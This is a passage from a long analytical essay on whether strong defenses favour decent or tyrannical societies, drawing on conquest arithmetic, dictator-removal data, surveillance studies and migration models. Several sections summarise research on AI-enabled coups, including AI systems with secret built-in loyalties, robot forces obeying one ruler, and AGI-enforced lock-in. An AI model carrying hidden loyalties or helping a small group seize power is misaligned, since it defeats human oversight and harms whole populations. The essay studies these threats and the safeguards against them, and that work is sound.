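If a third of conquests succeed in this sense, the decent side needs about an 83 percent chance of winning for war to be better than leaving the borders alone. If fewer than one in six succeed, war is the worse choice even when victory is certain.

A decent society's wealth may not help it win, either. Jones (2021), in *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies*, built on Hirshleifer's result that a rich side can lose to a poor one because it gives up more when it moves people from production to fighting. If a rich society with 100 units of resources puts a tenth of them into arms and a poor neighbor with 20 puts in three-quarters, the neighbor outspends it 15 to 10. Jones extended this to many societies on a map and found that power was low relative to wealth in the central regions and high relative to wealth at the edges. He applied the model to Europe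 in the first millennium, where such a mismatch could produce a long decline in social complexity.

Jones and Turchin agree that the frontier is dangerous, but Turchin argues that pressure from the steppe leads farming societies to build larger states, while Jones argues that pressure from the edges pulls complex societies apart. Either could happen, depending on whether the threatened society organizes in time. In both cases, being pleasant to live in gives a society an advantage in war only where the things that make it pleasant also help it fight.

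### Competition that needs no conquest

Conquest and the threat of it sometimes do better at promoting benign values. Millidge, who expects war between galaxies to favor defenders, argued in a December 2025 talk that human values such as kindness and fairness came from competition. A group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight each other, so selection favors cooperation and the feelings that sustain it, such as anger at cheats. He thinks the liberal societies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries outcompeted most others partly because liberalism lets people who disagree work together. He thought a world of many competing AI systems might develop similar values.

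He said this requires competitors with roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also be able to gain from trade, communicate, and remember how others have behaved. Cheating must be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it, but others must be able to detect and punish it. Finally, the competitors must be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, because people who can't do this rely on general rules such as not stealing.

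Most of these conditions are easier to meet when conquest is hard. A successful conqueror destroys the equality of power and ends the relationship with the loser. A standard game shows why the relationship matters. Two neighbors each get 3 a year if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and one who cheats a cooperative neighbor gets 5 that year. If neither ever forgives being cheated, cooperation is worthwhile only when the chance that they will deal with each other again the next year is at least half. Strong defenses raise that chance by keeping both neighbors in existence.

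Complete safety may be a problem too. Millidge thinks that when pressure disappears, values tend to drift in directions nobody would endorse, because there are many more ways to go wrong than right. The condition about power also limits his optimism. One reader objected that people have been good mainly to others of similar strength, and have treated other animals much worse.

The economist Robin Hanson also worries about drift but takes a darker view of competition. In a 2026 essay he uses "good" and "evil" for what societies praise and condemn. Early human norms required sharing and forbade hitting, threatening and forming cliques. Yet foragers became smarter mostly by learning to look cooperative while plotting with allies. Hanson sees the same pattern later, when war drove most cultural evolution among farmers and capitalism drove it in the industrial era. Selection was strongest in the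 parts of life that people considered harsh or selfish, and norms then adapted to support those activities, as when religions came to bless wars.

He thinks it plausible that throughout the industrial era, selection has been too weak to keep the parts of life that capitalism does not run from drifting toward values that make a society less able to last. Since the Second World War, he says, fast-changing culture driven by activists has also grown strong enough to limit both nations and capitalism. Our civilization might fall before this is corrected, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might replace it. So he opposes a world government that would control competition to protect current values, which he doesn't consider stable enough to be worth protecting that way. He argues that something unusual, such as open inquiry, can last only as part of a way of life that can compete.

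A reader asked why psychopaths are rare if "evil" traits are so useful. Hanson's account can partly explain this, because a successful schemer also has to seem good and keep allies. A larger difficulty is that what survives competition may not be worth preserving. For someone who values open inquiry, the Amish are a strong example.

Hanson wants capitalism to run most things, and firms compete without armies. He does not propose more war. His argument and Millidge's both count against a world without competition, but they are much weaker as arguments for conquest, because strong borders still leave room for peaceful competition.

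### "Let goodness conquer all that it can defend"

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, defends conquest more directly in *Let goodness conquer all that it can defend* (2026), using a deliberately hard example. He is glad that Europeans colonized North America, despite the Trail of Tears, smallpox and the many other atrocities, because it produced the United States and its democracy. He thinks people at the time should have tried to bring the perpetrators to justice, but that stopping colonization altogether would have been a mistake. He also finds it plausible that he is wrong, and that trade, immigration and gradual mixing would have led to something better.

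Many readers objected, and one pointed out that most of the people who might have called it a bad bargain had died, along with their families. Habryka suggested comparing societies by asking people which one they would rather live in. In reply, a critic imagined a future in which trillions of AIs have largely replaced humanity and say in a poll that they prefer the world this way. Their answer would not justify the replacement, because a society can be better than the one before it even if creating it was wrong.

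Others disputed whether the conquest had produced the good results. Many of the democratic ideas came from Europe, and the United States adopted its constitution before most of its westward expansion. One reader argued that slavery and the expulsion of Native Americans delayed and weakened freedom rather than helping to bring it about. Another compared the argument to telling a brilliant doctor that her abusive childhood had been worth it. If peaceful settlement could have produced a similar democracy, conquest has to do better than that, not just better than a continent with no United States.

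It is also hard to tell in advance which side is good. One reader noted that supporters of Alexander, Napoleon and Genghis Khan all described their conquests as spreading something good. In the arithmetic, *p* is the chance that the decent side wins, but both armies will usually think they are the decent side. A rule that permits conquest by the good will in practice also permit it by anyone convinced of their own virtue.

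Habryka had argued almost the opposite the day before, in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*. In one of his stories, a wise king's realm grows as neighboring peoples choose to join it. Each new province helps protect the kingdom from foreign armies but not from its own nobles. A noble poisons the king, whose successor rules the enlarged kingdom "with an iron fist." Habryka's historical examples include the philosopher-emperor Marcus Aurelius, whose son Commodus cared more about gladiators than governing. He contrasts these with George Washington, who gave up power and left a system that could outlast him.

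If uniting the world gives a decent victor a 30 percent chance of being captured in this way, a risk it would not have faced within its old borders, the threshold for war in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Strong defenses against foreigners don't reduce this risk, because the people who capture the government are already inside. One reader of the essay concluded that many city-states are safer than one empire, since the decay of a single city is not a global catastrophe. Strong defenses would keep such cities independent, but the people of a decayed city would have to deal with their rulers without outside help.

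## Can rulers still be removed from within?

How easily the people of a decayed city could remove their rulers depends on who holds its defenses. After his army took Barcelona in 1714, Philip V of Spain ordered a fortress built beside the city, with guns that could fire into the streets. The fortress helped protect Barcelona from foreign armies, but it also made it harder for residents to drive out the king's garrison. They demolished most of it in the nineteenth century.

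### The same technology in different hands

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The sender's phone can encrypt the message in a fraction of a second. Unless someone finds a shortcut, encryption gives anyone with a phone a far larger defensive advantage than any castle gave its lord.

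Police can get around encryption without guessing the key, by recruiting an informer or arresting someone whose phone is unlocked. If each member of a group has an independent 1 percent chance of giving it away, a group of 10 stays secret about 90 percent of the time and a group of 200 only about 13 percent. Encryption therefore protects a small conspiracy better than the organizers of a mass protest. It also protects secret police who want to hide their orders from a court. If the government makes phone companies hand over a copy of every key, only officials keep their protection.

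80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts encrypted messages among the new tools for rebellion. He thinks the balance might hold or even shift toward freedom, but sees a credible chance that technology will bring greater control over the population.

An automated guard force of armed machines would obey whoever has the command codes. A town council with the codes could use the machines to keep out both bandits and the capital's army, while a ruler with the codes could use them to keep the townspeople out of the palace.

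The machines also reduce the number of people who could refuse an order. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through 20 officers, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing and stopping it. The order gets through about 12 percent of the time. If two operators who are equally likely to refuse replace the 20 officers, it gets through 81 percent of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, since rulers pick loyal officers and one refusal may encourage another, but a shorter chain still leaves fewer chances for someone to refuse.

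A ruler may have powerful subjects with defenses of their own. The castles that let medieval lords abuse their villagers also helped the lords restrain their king. Magna Carta, which King John of England accepted in 1215, allowed 25 barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke its terms. The villagers gained little from this, but the king was less secure than he would have been if he had owned every castle.

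### How dictators have lost power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by nonconstitutional means. That excludes those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish what happened in 303 cases:

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
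|---|---|---|
| **Coup** | 205 | 68% |
| **Popular uprising** | 32 | 11% |
| **Public pressure to democratize** | 30 | 10% |
| **Assassination** | 20 | 7% |
| **Foreign intervention** | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any removal of a ruler by regime insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. One example is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

If these proportions are a guide, shutting out foreign armies protects dictators much less than removing the checks inside their countries would. Suppose a dictator has a 10 percent chance each year of losing power in one of these five ways, divided as in Svolik's data. Ignoring old age, and assuming that blocking one route leaves the others unchanged, his average time in power would be:

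| What can no longer happen | Average time in power |
|---|---|
| **Nothing is ruled out** | 10 years |
| **Foreign intervention** | 10.6 years |
| **Coups and uprisings** | 46 years |
| **Foreign intervention, coups and uprisings** | 61 years |

Secure borders keep this dictator in power about seven months longer if his generals and subjects can still remove him, but about 15 years longer if they can't. Foreign armies therefore matter most where internal checks have already failed. Svolik's examples of "established autocrats," who have taken so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them, fit this pattern. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

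The numbers also cover the removal of rulers, not the end of dictatorships, so a high rate of coups shows that rulers are insecure but not that their subjects are free. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed Tunisia's president in 1987 and then ruled as a dictator himself for 23 years. Some coups do lead to freedom. Portuguese officers overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974, and free elections followed a year later. For every breakdown of an autocratic regime from 1946 to 2010 in countries with more than a million people, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded whether a democracy or a new autocracy followed.

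Subjects are usually not the ones who remove a dictator. In Svolik's data, uprisings and pressure to democratize together account for only about a fifth of the removals. This supports Caplan (2007), *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, which argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how far the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. Mises thought that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow, so democracies and dictatorships with the same public opinion would have the same policies.

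### Foreign pressure behind domestic removals

Foreign powers may contribute to removals that Svolik attributes to insiders or protesters. In 1982 Argentina's generals forced out President Leopoldo Galtieri days after Britain defeated his army in the Falkland Islands. In 1963 South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed Ngo Dinh Diem after learning that the United States would not oppose a coup. Foreign threats can also push a ruler into reforms he would otherwise block, as Acemoglu and Robinson argued.

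The 5 percent figure is therefore a low estimate of the foreign contribution to removals. For foreign pressure to account for half of all removals, it would have to have been decisive in about 136 of the 287 that Svolik attributes to other causes. If it decided a fifth of the coups, the foreign share would rise to about 19 percent. Internal checks would still matter more, though secure borders would prevent more removals than the direct count suggests.

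A ruler with dangerous neighbors needs capable generals, who may overthrow him. If a few fortifications are enough to protect the border, he can keep a smaller army, which leaves fewer officers able to depose him but also fewer soldiers to use against his subjects. The net effect depends on what he does with the savings. He might replace the army with a palace guard that couldn't fight a foreign war but could still disperse protesters.

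Foreign armies rescue dictators as well as remove them. In 2011 Saudi troops entered Bahrain at its king's invitation while his government was suppressing protests. Strong border defenses would not have kept them out, because whoever controls the border can open it. Such defenses could therefore help a ruler keep out liberators while he still admits foreign troops who support him. Rulers might send less help abroad if they no longer feared what an unfriendly neighbor could do to them, but they might still fear that their own people would follow that neighbor's example.

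Svolik's data stop in 2008. The introduction to Kendall-Taylor's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* notes that coups had long been the greatest danger to dictators, but that the Arab Spring renewed attention to popular protest. Protesters drove out Tunisia's Ben Ali in January 2011. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, survived that year's protests with help from Iran and Russia, but rebels overthrew him in December 2024. A government can survive when outsiders remove its ruler. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his vice president took over.

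### How a ruler escapes his allies

A dictator can free himself from internal checks without any new technology. In Svolik's account, he usually begins by sharing power with allies, because he doesn't control enough resources to rule alone. No court can enforce their bargain, so the allies' only real deterrent is the threat to replace him. But a rebellion might fail, so they hesitate when he takes a little more than his share. Each time he gets away with it, they have less power to stop him later.

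If a dictator's first power grab has an even chance of provoking a successful rebellion and the odds never change, he survives four grabs about 6 percent of the time. If each success instead halves the risk of the next grab, he survives all four about 31 percent of the time, and by then the danger is small. Svolik expects such a rise to be rare but to happen in all kinds of dictatorships.

A dictator's allies can make it harder for him to grab more power by setting up a ruling council or politburo that meets regularly under formal rules, because they are then more likely to notice an attempt early. Svolik thinks this also prevents misunderstandings from causing unnecessary fights that could destabilize the regime. By preventing such fights, the council can help the dictatorship last.

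### Surveillance

Rulers of large empires had trouble watching everyone because their attention was limited, and they had to rely on local agents, who diluted their orders. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin cites a Chinese proverb about this, "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." He thinks modern transport had already made distance a weaker limit by the 1940s, which partly explains the totalitarian empires of that time. He also thinks automation may now remove the limit on attention. He points out that an authoritarian government can now let a protest happen instead of stopping it, identify the people who came and quietly go after them later. He fears that 500 people, or even a board of five, could control a country this way.

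In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 in a global database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies and found about 28,000 by police and other public security agencies.

Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a division of a province, was one standard deviation higher, police purchases there were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places that own the most of it are also the most prone to unrest.

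To get around the problem, the team used combinations of weather conditions, such as thunder, rain and visibility, that predicted where unrest would break out when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether such weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. An additional standard deviation of the technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference.

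Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies outside public security had no detectable effect either. This suggests the result came from policing rather than from a general advantage of places that adopt new technology. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. So surveillance can reduce the number of officers who might refuse an order.

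However, the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about half. Beraja and colleagues also do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Most local unrest is far from an attempt to overthrow the government, and the study did not examine coups.

As a rough comparison, though, if this technology had prevented a quarter of the removals by uprising or pressure to democratize in Svolik's data, it would have kept about 15 or 16 dictators in power. Foreign intervention removed about as many. Surveillance of ministers and generals could keep many more in power, because they carry out most removals.

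Police purchases of the technology can also spur its development. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses, and their chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Beraja and colleagues infer that autocratic rule and innovation can support each other in this field. A tyrant with strong defenses might therefore keep up with freer rivals in the technologies that keep him in power.

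### Soldiers who can refuse

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the population, and within days a military court tried Ceaușescu and soldiers shot him. Buterin argues that people in the chain of command have also prevented nuclear wars, allowed the opening of the Berlin Wall and saved lives during the Holocaust. He writes that this check disappears if armies consist of robots.

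Soldiers' refusal to fire on crowds has still mattered in recent years. In August 2024 Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country after the army declined to shoot at crowds defying a curfew. In October 2025 soldiers in Madagascar refused to fire on young protesters and joined them, and one of their colonels became president. Neither government could send machines in the soldiers' place. These cases show what an autocrat would gain by automating his security forces, though they can't show how much AI already helps autocrats survive.

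People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, or at least not to resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without that cooperation. A head of state might deploy systems that are loyal to him personally rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty that survives when the military adopts the system. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The paper proposes training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the most capable ones among several institutions.

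Democracies face this danger too. An elected president could use a loyal automated force to cancel the next election, and in a world where defense dominates, no foreign army could reverse it.

The same technology can also make coups against dictators easier, but only for people with access to it. A general can no longer seize the palace if he has no soldiers and cannot command the machines, while an engineer who controls the machines' software updates might be able to seize it alone. Automation would then replace a large group of potential plotters with a small one, which the ruler could watch more closely.

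### Rulers and laws that do not die

A ruler who no longer needs to fear protesters or generals still grows old, and his successor may want something different. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes several ways advanced AI could remove this limit on his rule as well.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* describes one design based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. A government would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. Every military and police machine would obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building machines that didn't. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. It could also reload the original at any time to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares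 this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

He notes that a single country could do this within its own borders. The arrangement could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a share of global power. A permanent defensive advantage would let it keep that share without conquering anyone.

The plan depends on training an AGI to have exactly the intended goal, which nobody can yet do reliably, and mistakes in the constitution might last as long as the machines enforce it. The plan need not serve tyranny, since a constitution could require elections and its machines could refuse to obey a president who ignored the result. Whether it does depends on who writes the constitution and whether the people who live under it can change it.

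MacAskill's second possibility is a ruler who never dies. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate his personality closely. Copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill writes that such a regime could last indefinitely "absent external interference," which unbeatable borders would prevent.

This would solve the problem of allies only if the copies cooperated. A copy of Stalin would also want to be the sole ruler, which would put the two in conflict however alike they were. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed. He would be safer with officials designed to obey him than with copies of himself.

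Designed obedience could extend to everyone. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects sincerely approved of him would not need to watch them. Even in free societies, parents who design their children's values could end moral progress without intending any harm, if that progress depends partly on new generations seeing things differently from their parents.

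### Does Caplan's argument survive secure borders?

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter he previewed for Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether the great totalitarian regimes ended quickly by luck or because such regimes can't last. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that how long totalitarianism lasts depends mainly on succession.

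He also thought that as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it exposes them, some lose faith in the system. In Econlib (2010) he applied this to the Soviet Union, which he thought fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation were half-hearted Communists who weren't ruthless enough to keep power. He wrote that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, including anyone who had ever visited the West, and would still be in power.

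A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5 percent chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of a truly perpetual one is much lower.

Where defense dominates and there are many states, a ruler who can safely fall behind his rivals could also escape much of the dilemma by keeping his heirs and officials at home. He may still want foreign medicine, machines or luxuries, but he can decide how much contact to allow in exchange.

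The effect could be large. Suppose each new leader has a 30 percent chance of being a reformer if he has seen the outside world and a 10 percent chance if he hasn't. The chance of five successions in a row without a reformer is about 17 percent if the leaders have seen the outside world and about 59 percent if they haven't. If the ruler never dies, there are no successions to bring in a reformer.

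Exposure to the outside world may do less than Caplan supposed. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his father called him home, and he became one of the most brutal rulers of his time. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland before succeeding his father as dictator of North Korea. Both inherited a regime in which reform could have cost them their power or their lives. If outside experience rarely changes such rulers, secure borders remove a weaker check than Caplan's dilemma implies.

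Strong defenses could also help reformers. One reader of Caplan's 2005 post pointed out that would-be despots use foreign enemies as an excuse to claim extraordinary powers, and that a world government would have none to blame. The same would apply to a state that nobody could invade. Its ruler could still accuse his opponents of plotting at home, as Stalin did. But a reformer who wanted to loosen control would not have to worry that a neighbor would exploit the confusion.

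### Signs of who holds the defenses

One test of a society's defenses is whether they would still work if the ruler were the attacker. Encryption would still protect people if the keys exist only on their own phones, but not if the government has copies. A force of guard machines would protect them only if someone other than the ruler, such as a court or an elected council, could order the machines to stand down and they would obey.

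Whether a ruler can be removed from within also depends on how many people's cooperation he needs and how easily he can replace them. A government that replaces 20 officers with two operators becomes more dangerous to its subjects, even if it has never harmed anyone. The danger is smaller if the two operators answer to different institutions than if the ruler appoints both.

Past departures from office are better evidence than written promises that a ruler can be removed. If a ruler left after losing an election or a court case, the security forces were not willing to keep him in power. That evidence becomes outdated when machines replace those forces, so even a country with a long record of peaceful transfers needs to check who commands the machines. Public approval of the ruler is weaker evidence, and it would be worthless if he could design the people who gave it.

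Spending can also show whom a government fears. At a defensive advantage of 99 to 1, the owner in the contest model could deter every raid for about 1 percent of the land's value. A state in that position that spends 15 percent of its income on armed force is probably not spending most of it on the border. Some of the rest goes to fighting ordinary crime, but the timing of purchases can help to distinguish that from suppressing dissent. In China, police purchases of facial recognition rose most in the quarter after protests.

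## What still spreads good values, and how closed societies avoid it

Even if nobody can invade or overthrow a government, its people can move away, its neighbors can grow richer, and its officials can start to copy what works abroad. These changes lower *g*, harsh societies' gain from everything except conquest, but they may be too small to make a difference within a period people care about.

### How slowly groups replace each other

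The best-known evidence on how fast competition between groups spreads customs comes from New Guinea, where anthropologists recorded how often clans broke up, usually after losing a war. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used these records in 1995 to test whether such competition could spread a helpful custom. A defeated clan's customs were more likely to disappear than its people, because most members survived, fled and joined other groups (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich 2003).

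*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* estimates that 10 percent of clans go extinct every 25 years. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin gives a rate of 18 percent for the Mae Enga, one of the strongest cases in the 1995 study.

Suppose a tenth of all clans have a helpful custom and only clans without it break up. The surviving clans of both kinds divide the vacant land in proportion to their numbers. If 10 percent of the clans without the custom break up each generation, the custom takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, to reach nine-tenths of all clans. At 18 percent, it takes about 22 generations, or 550 years. Soltis and his colleagues estimated a similar range of 500 to 1,000 years.

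War drove most of this turnover, so without conquest the process would probably be even slower. War also did not reliably produce anything better. By Turchin's account, about 35 percent of Mae Enga men in New Guinea died from war, yet no large complex societies developed there, even though farming in New Guinea is almost as old as in the Fertile Crescent. Neighboring clans may have been too similar for much to change when one replaced another.

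Where groups did differ, the winning custom wasn't necessarily the kinder one. In southern Sudan, the Nuer's rules about marriage payments held together larger tribes than the neighboring Dinka had. Richerson and colleagues report that the Nuer could therefore field larger forces and expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense.

### Copying a neighbor

A practice can spread much faster if people copy it while their own group survives. Richerson and colleagues describe several rules people seem to follow when choosing whom to imitate, including copying the successful, the prestigious and the majority. Copying the successful can bring a foreign practice into a country within a few years, while copying the majority protects whatever is already common there, good or bad.

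*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's doubts about treating this process as natural selection. People learn from many others and from their own experience, so a custom, unlike a child, has no clear parent. Good practices can still spread if Sterelny is right, but his objection suggests that a society will pick up foreign practices piece by piece, and its ruler may be able to choose which ones.

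Around 1930, Stalin's government hired the firm of Albert Kahn, the architect of Ford's factories in Detroit, to design tractor plants and hundreds of other industrial buildings, but it did not adopt American-style elections. The strategy-stealing assumption applies in reverse here, because a tyrant can copy a free society's productive methods and keep his own aims.

Machines are also easier to copy than institutions. A visitor can watch an assembly line work in one afternoon, and a factory owner can try out a single machine. An independent court protects people only if officials expect one another to obey its rulings, including rulings against the head of state, so a ruler can't easily test one for a month before committing to it.

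The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that ideas spread unusually well in early modern Europe because it had many rulers but a single community of scholars. For example, after the Inquisition banned Galileo's books, he had the manuscript of his last major work smuggled out of Italy, and a printer in Leiden published it in 1638.

A new idea is more likely to survive somewhere if many rulers decide independently whether to suppress it. If each ruler has an 80 percent chance of suppressing it, the idea has a 20 percent chance of surviving in a single empire, but about an 89 percent chance of surviving in at least one of ten separate countries. It can then reach the rest only if books and people can cross their borders.

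Strong defenses could help preserve such a system. Leiden survived a Spanish siege in 1574 because the Dutch cut their dikes and sailed a relief fleet across the flooded fields. A Europe of well-defended states would have been harder for any one ruler to unite and censor.

But Europe's rivalry also involved almost constant war. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel attributes much of Europe's later growth to the fact that no empire controlled the continent after Rome fell. The competition he describes was military as well as commercial and intellectual. Rulers put up with troublesome thinkers and skilled foreigners partly because they needed revenue and weapons. When Louis XIV outlawed French Protestantism in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg, who was building up a large army, offered the refugees land and tax relief. A ruler with no enemies to fear might have been less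 welcoming. The European record therefore shows that divided power can spread ideas, but not how well it would do so in a world without conquest.

### People who leave

Boyd and Richerson studied a third process, migration, in *Voting with Your Feet* (2009). People tend to move to societies that are richer, safer and fairer than their own. If the newcomers adopt local ways, the beliefs and institutions that attracted them spread without conquest.

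The model has two possible outcomes. If local customs are strong enough to keep societies different despite migration, the attractive customs become the most common but never eliminate the alternatives. If migration overwhelms local customs, the result also depends on each society's initial size, so a small good society may lose its character to newcomers from a large bad one.

Migration could greatly reduce a bad society's share of the population. In a hypothetical example, two societies each start with half of the total population, and births equal deaths in both. If 2 percent of the people in the worse society move to the better one each year, after a century the worse society has 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7 percent, of the total. If its government closes the border at the start, the worse society still has half of the total after a century.

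| Worse society's share of the population | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2% leave each year** | 30% | 18% | 7% |
| **2% leave, but births add 2% a year** | 40% | 33% | 24% |
| **0.2% leave each year** | 48% | 45% | 41% |
| **Border shut** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, only the worse society has more births than deaths, and migrants adopt the lower birth rate of their new home. The worse society's population barely shrinks, while the better one's triples.

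An outflow of 2 percent a year is very high by ordinary standards. EBSCO's *Human migration* counts about 281 million international migrants in 2020, or 3.6 percent of the world's population, and that total includes people who moved decades earlier. But the annual rate can approach 2 percent when one society is much worse than its neighbor and people can reach the neighbor. Nearly three million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, an average of more than 1 percent of its population a year. The government then closed the border in Berlin and built the Wall.

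A ruler can lose many people and still keep control, however. More than seven million Venezuelans, roughly a quarter of the population, left in the decade after 2014, and Nicolás Maduro stayed in power until US forces captured him. Emigration can even help a ruler, because the people most willing to leave are often those who would otherwise have protested. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail for Florida from the port of Mariel.

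Most rulers have still had reason to worry about emigration, because their subjects pay taxes and serve in armies. If a ruler collects 1 unit of tax from each of 50 subjects and 43 of them leave, his revenue falls from 50 to 7. He can respond by treating people better or by stopping them from leaving.

A ruler whose machines farm the land and guard the border can let anyone leave and still keep his half of the territory, with fewer people to feed. The emigrants gain a great deal, but they and their hosts, now 93 percent of the population, must share the other half, with only about 54 percent as much land per person as before. If the ruler could design subjects who never wanted to leave, he would keep his population too.

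The better society also has to let people in. IZA World of Labor's *Demographic and economic determinants of migration* lists income gaps, age structure and existing networks of migrants among the causes of migration, but calls tighter migration policy the most significant obstacle. A free country that turns refugees away therefore helps a tyrant keep his people, since being allowed to leave is of little use to those who have nowhere to go.

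### Do newcomers change their values?

Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, reviewed the evidence and found that migrants seldom adopt all local values within their own lifetimes, but their children and grandchildren often move much of the way. This matters because many people in rich countries worry that migration brings the values of worse societies into better ones. In a study of four generations in the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes about subjects such as family, religion and government shifted at least halfway toward the American average between the first generation and the second, and 23 had done so by the fourth. Attitudes related to trust changed more than family and moral values.

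In Mesoudi's first model, a tenth of the people in each of five groups move in every period. Without pressure to adopt local ways, differences between the groups vanish within about 30 periods. But a mild tendency to copy the local majority is enough to preserve larger differences than researchers typically find between real countries. This tendency is less effective at preserving differences if migrants learn only from one another.

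Cooperation is harder to preserve, because people who cheat can do better than people who don't. The second model starts with a group in which everyone cooperates and punishes cheats, and then adds migrants who all cheat. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, *u* the cost to a cooperator of punishing when nearly everyone cheats, and *v* the penalty a cheat suffers when nearly everyone punishes. Cooperators do better than cheats as long as their share of the group stays above

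*p*\* = (*c* + *u*) / (*v* + *u*)

With *c* = 0.2, *u* = 0.1 and a penalty of *v* = 0.5, cooperators need to make up at least half the group. They need to be only a quarter of it if the penalty is 1.1, but three-quarters if it is 0.3. A society with effective courts can therefore take in many more people from badly run places than one where cheats usually escape punishment.

If newcomers never adopted local ways, the steady inflow would eventually push the cooperators below this threshold, and the group's success would speed this up by attracting more migrants. Mesoudi deliberately chose an extreme case, since real migrants are not all cheats. He cites research that found that migration in general had no effect on corruption in the receiving country, while migration from highly corrupt countries had a small effect that faded over time. In 2015, about 13 percent of people in Britain and the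 United States were born abroad, and close to 30 percent in Switzerland and Australia. At these levels, migration seems more likely to spread the values of the society people choose than to destroy them, provided newcomers mix with everyone else.

### What a closed border costs

Migration, trade and growth can reinforce each other. An IMF account of migration history (2025) describes a "virtuous spiral" in which trading communities grew richer, attracted more people and exchanged more ideas. A closed society gives up these gains, and whether its ruler can withstand the loss depends on its size.

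Economists have a simple formula for one part of the cost. Let λ be the share of a country's spending that goes to goods made at home. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how strongly people cut back on imports when importing becomes more expensive. At ε = 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 percent relative to spending on home goods. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a wide class of models these two numbers are enough to calculate how a change in trade affects real income. If a country stops trading, λ rises to 1, and the share of real income it loses is

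1 − λ^(1/ε)

Arkolakis and colleagues define ε as a negative number, but the formula here uses its absolute value. The United States bought about 93 percent of its goods at home around 2000, so λ = 0.93, and with ε = 5 the loss is about 1.4 percent. A small country that buys half of its goods abroad loses about 13 percent. If foreign goods are harder to replace, so that ε is 2, its loss rises to about 29 percent.

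For a ruler, this loss is like an insurance premium. Suppose his income rises and falls with the national economy, and an open border adds some chance that he loses power and gets nothing. He does better to close the border if that added chance is greater than the share of his income he would lose by closing it, whether that share is 1.4 percent or 13 percent.

Large societies therefore lose the least from isolation, because they can make almost everything themselves. A tyrant who held an entire galaxy would give up very little by refusing to trade with the next one.

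### Japan's opening as an experiment

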